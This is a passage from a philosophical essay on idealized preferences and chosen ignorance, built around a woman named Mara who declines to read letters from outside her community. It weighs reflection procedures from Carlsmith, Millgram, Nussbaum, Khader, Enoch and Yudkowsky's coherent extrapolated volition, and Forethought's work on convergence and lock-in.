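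The doctor might try to avoid assuming a procedure by having hers checked. Carlsmith tries this on himself, supposing that what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years, provided they take no step of reasoning that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. He immediately wonders why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checkers. If every checker needs ten more to check it, the fifth layer contains 100,000 copies, and it can't begin checking until a sixth layer has approved it.

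In practice, people often ignore this regress. Someone buying a used car has a mechanic inspect it but doesn't hire a second mechanic to check the first. The doctor can likewise compare two procedures Mara could use and recommend the more thorough one. The regress matters only if the doctor claims that a particular procedure defines what is good for Mara. In that case, wherever the doctor stops adding checks, Mara can ask why she stopped there. The doctor then can't object to Mara's rule merely because nobody has checked it, since the doctor's own procedure also rests on an unchecked step.

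### The community's reply

The elders can make the same complaint about the doctor. They may say that she would care less about choosing her own work if she had spent ten years in shared worship, and that she is the one who needs idealizing. They may also be right that she is uninformed. Suppose she has heard all twelve facts in favour of leaving but only two of the eight in favour of staying. Mara and the doctor can then each truthfully say that the other has not heard the whole case.

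These complaints are equally true, but their consequences differ. If the doctor learned everything Mara knows, she would have heard at most six facts for staying and twelve for leaving, so her verdict would not change, whereas Mara's would if she learned everything the doctor knows. Anyone who knows what each of them has heard can work this out without first deciding which life is better. But the comparison gives every fact the same weight, and the elders might say that one fact about worship is worth ten about wages. They might also deny that hearing sixteen more facts, for a total of twenty, would make Mara a better judge, if they think letters from outside corrupt their readers.

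Yudkowsky tries to use the symmetry between opponents constructively by asking what advice he would give to imaginary al-Qaeda programmers who are building a very powerful AI and honestly fear making a terrible mistake. He decides to follow the same advice himself. It would be useless for him to tell them to adopt his values, or for them to tell him to obey the Qur'an, because neither side would listen. Each can only give general advice that might save someone from errors they don't know they are making, such as not to trust their present self too much and to take everyone's wishes into account.

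The elders could try the same exercise. If they want the doctor to listen to them with an open mind, and perhaps to join them, they can't recommend as a general policy that people refuse to hear the other side. This argument against closed inquiry doesn't depend on the doctor's values, but it fails against a community that seeks no converts and is happy for everyone to keep the views they grew up with. Yudkowsky also considers only people who are afraid of being wrong. The self-modifier isn't, so he has no reason to ask what advice he would give to an opponent.

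### Trusted critics

Someone whose view excludes every premise that could count against it can still be reached without argument. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* (Millgram 2014) discusses a proposal by the philosophers Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji that a trusted critic can do this. On their account, the person hears the criticism almost as if it were their own, and loses track of which premises are theirs and which are the critic's. For example, Mara's aunt might mention that Mara's brother sounds happy these days, and Mara might repeat this to a friend before remembering that her view excludes it.

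Millgram accepts that this can work but asks why it is legitimate. If Mara absorbs a premise from someone she likes, and her view commits her to rejecting that premise, she may have made a mistake. He compares her to couples who take on each other's tastes and opinions. Their old preferences in films and music often come back after a divorce, which suggests that they had been accommodating each other rather than discovering what was good. The method also works for both sides, because a kindly elder could unsettle a doubter in the same way.

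He also suspects that Fisch and Benbaji overestimate how closed most views are. In his experience, people's positions, including his own, usually fail when someone questions them using premises their holders already accept. People protect their positions by refusing to continue, like Euthyphro, who remembers an appointment when Socrates' questions become awkward. If that is right, the doctor may not need any premises that Mara doesn't already accept. She can ask Mara how a rule for finding the best life can be a good one if nearly everyone Mara has heard from stayed.

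Millgram suggests using reflective equilibrium differently. People could treat the fit between their judgements and principles as a signal to try out some alien views, rather than as proof that they can stop. Mara's contentment at (4, 0) would then be her cue to listen to her brother for a while. This has the advantage of giving her a next step at the point where her present rule has none. But it is a rival procedure, and she would have to be willing to adopt it. Applied without limit, it would also keep unsettling someone who had already heard all twenty facts.

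### Small steps, each approving the next

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests a gentler way to avoid choosing an ideal procedure in advance. People would start with small improvements they already trust, such as removing the threat of catastrophe or destructive conflict. The slightly improved people would then choose the next improvement, probably better than the original people could. The commenter is probably the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In his reply, Carlsmith praises the detail of a post the commenter wrote in 2012, and Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) fits that description.

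The proposal improves on self-ratification because each state has to approve the next one beforehand. Mara today would refuse to let anyone turn her into a person who cares only about paperclips, so this requirement protects her from that change even if she would be grateful for it afterwards.

She is less well protected against gradual change. Suppose that worship matters 100 to her, and that at every stage she would accept a change that lowered this by 5. After twenty such changes, worship would not matter to her at all, though she would have rejected that outcome as a single change. The commenter does not claim to have solved this, and presents the method as a useful rule of thumb, not a definition of what is good. They expect the simple version to stop being useful once people have fixed the most obvious problems, leaving hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best. They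 also think that even simple improvements involve value judgements, because changing a person a little can shift the balance between conflicting desires.

The method does not exclude early closure either. If the first step someone approves is to stop all inquiry, the resulting person approves of staying as they are, and so does every later one. Each step has the required approval, but nobody learns anything. We could reasonably require early steps to leave later ones possible, but that condition comes from outside, and the person who wants to stop inquiry will ask what gives us the right to impose it.

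Small steps may still help people who close inquiry under pressure. If Mara stopped listening partly because she feared being shunned or was exhausted from wavering, she would probably welcome a promise from the elders and a month's rest, and might then want to hear more. The self-modifier, who is calm and safe and still prefers not to know, would go straight to the step that closes inquiry.

### Adaptive preferences

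Philosophers have developed this kind of outside judgement furthest in the debate on adaptive preferences, which people form in response to having few options. They disagree about whether to criticize such preferences for how they arose, for their effect on the person's life, or not at all.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objects that the fox's preference changes through a process he is unaware of, which spares him frustration. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. If Mara came to think badly of the city because she could never go there, she would resemble the fox. The self-modifier is deprived more thoroughly than the fox, but he knowingly plans his ignorance, so Elster's objection to hidden causes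 does not apply to him.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without a reliable supply of clean water. They knew no other way of living, so they apparently felt no anger about this until a government awareness programme reached them. Their lack of information was part of their deprivation, as it is for Mara. Nussbaum judges how people actually live by a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do and be. These include using one's mind in a way informed by adequate education and reflecting critically on how to live.

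She wants people to have these capabilities but does not require them to use them, just as a person with plenty of food may choose to fast. An outsider who accepts her list can therefore object if the elders' school taught Mara only one side, or if they lock the gate, but has much weaker grounds for objecting if Mara is educated, can leave at any time, and burns a letter. The self-modifier is a harder case because he uses his capability for critical reflection once, in order to destroy it. A subjectivist may also ask what gives the list authority over someone who does not care about its contents.

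Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) includes a prediction in its definition of adaptive preferences. On her account, an outsider should suspect a preference if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and if the person might well change it after scrutiny and in better conditions. Khader does not infer that someone with such a preference is generally unable to run their own life. She wants development workers to discuss with the people concerned what should change. On her approach, then, suspecting someone's preference does not give an outsider permission to override it.

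The suspicion may not be justified in Mara's case. She has food, friends and work she likes, so an outsider can call her conditions bad only by treating ignorance of other lives as a failure to flourish. Mara and the doctor disagree about whether it is one.

Donald Bruckner (*In Defense of Adaptive Preferences*, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences can be rational and worth acting on, and he separates the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them. This fits many ordinary cases. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to prefer teaching has adapted to a loss, but it would be insulting to tell her that she doesn't really want to teach. She knows what playing was like, though, while Mara's endorsement is based on the same four facts as her decision. People who lack options can often see what they are missing and judge how much it matters, but people who lack information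 may not know that they have lost anything, so their endorsement tells us less.

Enoch proposes a different test in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020): whether injustice caused the preference. Two Maras could have the same beliefs and the same rule and be equally uninformed, one because the elders have been stealing her post for years, and the other because she lives on an island and a storm sank the boat carrying hers. Injustice shaped only the first Mara's preference. Ignorance alone is therefore not enough to fail the test. People who choose ignorance for themselves usually pass, since nobody has wronged them, unless an unjust upbringing led them to choose it.

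The elders may reply that keeping harmful letters from young people is a duty, not an injustice. Enoch, a realist about value, can say that they are mistaken, but a subjectivist doctor can condemn what they did only by standards they may not share. Enoch is also writing about consent and autonomy, so his proposal applies most directly to what Mara's agreement allows others to do, such as taking her wages for the common fund. If the elders got her agreement by stealing her letters, they have a weak claim to the money, even if a fully informed Mara would have given it gladly.

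### When someone must choose for everyone

The doctor can leave Mara alone, but someone who designs a reflection procedure for a whole population has to decide what it does with people who would rather not know. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's scheme for guiding AI, faces this problem. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition, as opposed to his decision, is to have box B. The scheme applies this idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where these wishes agreed. Yudkowsky meant the scheme only as a starting point, and its first task would be to find out what people would want to replace it with.

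Yudkowsky adds that people's wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". This seems to conflict with the requirement of more knowledge when someone wishes not to know. In a similar case that Yudkowsky considers, Fred refuses even to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled, his term for wishes that contradict one another.

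The diagnosis fits a version of Mara who refuses to hear that her brother is happy but would be horrified to learn she had been wrong about him for thirty years. It does not fit the self-modifier, who would be content with an empty box as long as he could keep believing it held a diamond, and who plans never to open it.

Yudkowsky does not discuss this case, but his wording suggests that the self-modifier could tell the AI to ignore his occasional curiosity, but not the facts. Yudkowsky explains the clause about people's wishes as covering which of their desires and traits the AI should take into account. His reply to a question about circularity also supports this reading. He says that we can't ask what a person would mean by "wiser" if they were wiser, but we can ask what they would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then ask the resulting wiser person the same question.

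This breaks the circle that trapped the doctor, because the designers have decided that extrapolation begins with knowledge and speed, whatever the person thinks of them. The self-modifier can fairly complain that the designers have made the most important choice for him. They can answer, as a defender of Railton's advisor would, that the AI has to give the facts only to its model of him. That answer is good if the AI merely consults the model, but less good if the AI then rearranges his surroundings to suit someone who knows everything he refused to learn.

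Yudkowsky suggests some limits on this. If people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, he thinks the AI should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake. Similarly, the AI might prevent the elders from burning the only copies of the community's letters, but not make Mara read any. In the same essay, Yudkowsky partly withdraws these limits because he comes to see them as rules that people might choose later, and not necessarily as part of the starting procedure.

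His basic scheme also would not forbid closing inquiry for everyone if most people's extrapolated wishes agreed on it. He admits that if 80% of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He declines to add a list of rights to prevent this, because he expects he would get some of them wrong. At most, he allows a final judge who could look at the outcome and stop the process.

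A further argument from Yudkowsky seems to favour openness because it can be reversed, but learning is also hard to undo. He prefers to begin with a collective procedure because it can later give each person their own, whereas separate procedures could never combine to correct a mistake in how he had divided them. We could argue similarly that people can close an open inquiry later but can't reopen one they have sealed off. But Mara can burn a letter after reading it and still know what it said. For someone who values not knowing, an open procedure is irreversible too, unless the facts reach only a model of that person.

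### Early lock-in and disagreement

A designer probably can't count on most people ending up with the same values whichever procedure is chosen. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that even people with excellent AI advice are unlikely to agree on what makes the future good and be moved to pursue it. If idealization depends on how each person now wants to reflect, people will differ over how much weight to give their intuitions, whether to care about consistency, and how far reflection may take them from where they began. Mara and her brother already disagree about the last of these.

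Forethought compares moral reflection to random walks that start from the same point. In the simplest version, the average distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time, so people who reflect for a hundred times as long end up ten times as far apart. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls people towards the same values, which a moral realist would dispute. It also implies that people who stop early will agree more than people who continue. A community that stopped reflecting after a week might be unanimous, and an outsider could easily mistake this for the agreement that good reflection is supposed to produce.

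Better advice may not help people who want only limited reflection. The authors expect some people to accept only a process that cannot question certain starting beliefs, such as a religion or an overriding concern for the environment. They compare these people to politicians, who pick advisers to help carry out their programme, not to tell them that their values are mistaken. Even with a brilliant AI adviser, Mara might ask only how to be a better member of her community. The authors suspect, though they offer no survey evidence, that most people today would reject the whole idea of such reflection, expect it to change little, or find their idealized selves unpleasantly alien.

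They also list early lock-in among the things that could prevent a very good future even if people would otherwise agree. Lock-in here means that the people who make the most important decisions can no longer bring about such a future, even if they try. Another danger is an idea that almost anyone who considers it will adopt, and that then discourages them from giving it up. Lock-in differs from Mara's closed inquiry, because a well-informed government could lock in a bad arrangement, while Mara can close her mind in a free country without limiting anyone else. The danger is greatest when people who settled early make rules for everyone who comes later. If Mara is one of those people, outsiders can object to her decision without a theory of her ideal values, because it is also a decision about their lives.

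The essay presents compromise as more promising. It describes a case in which one group arranges the Milky Way according to common-sense values while another, with more demanding aims, takes the remaining galaxies, so that each gets nearly everything it wants. On a smaller scale, outsiders might leave Mara's community alone if it lets its children hear from people who left. Such bargains can fail if a few people hold all the power, if a majority bans what a minority values, or if some groups get their way by threatening others.

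The paper points out that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, so people may be more willing to accept a shared procedure now than they will be once they know what it gives them. This is a reason to choose early, although choosing early is also how lock-in happens. A person who did not know whether they would turn out like Mara or like her brother might accept a modest rule that nobody may stop the post and nobody has to open it. The self-modifier could tolerate that rule too. The elders who think that letters bewitch people would still object, because they do not trust Mara to leave the envelope closed.
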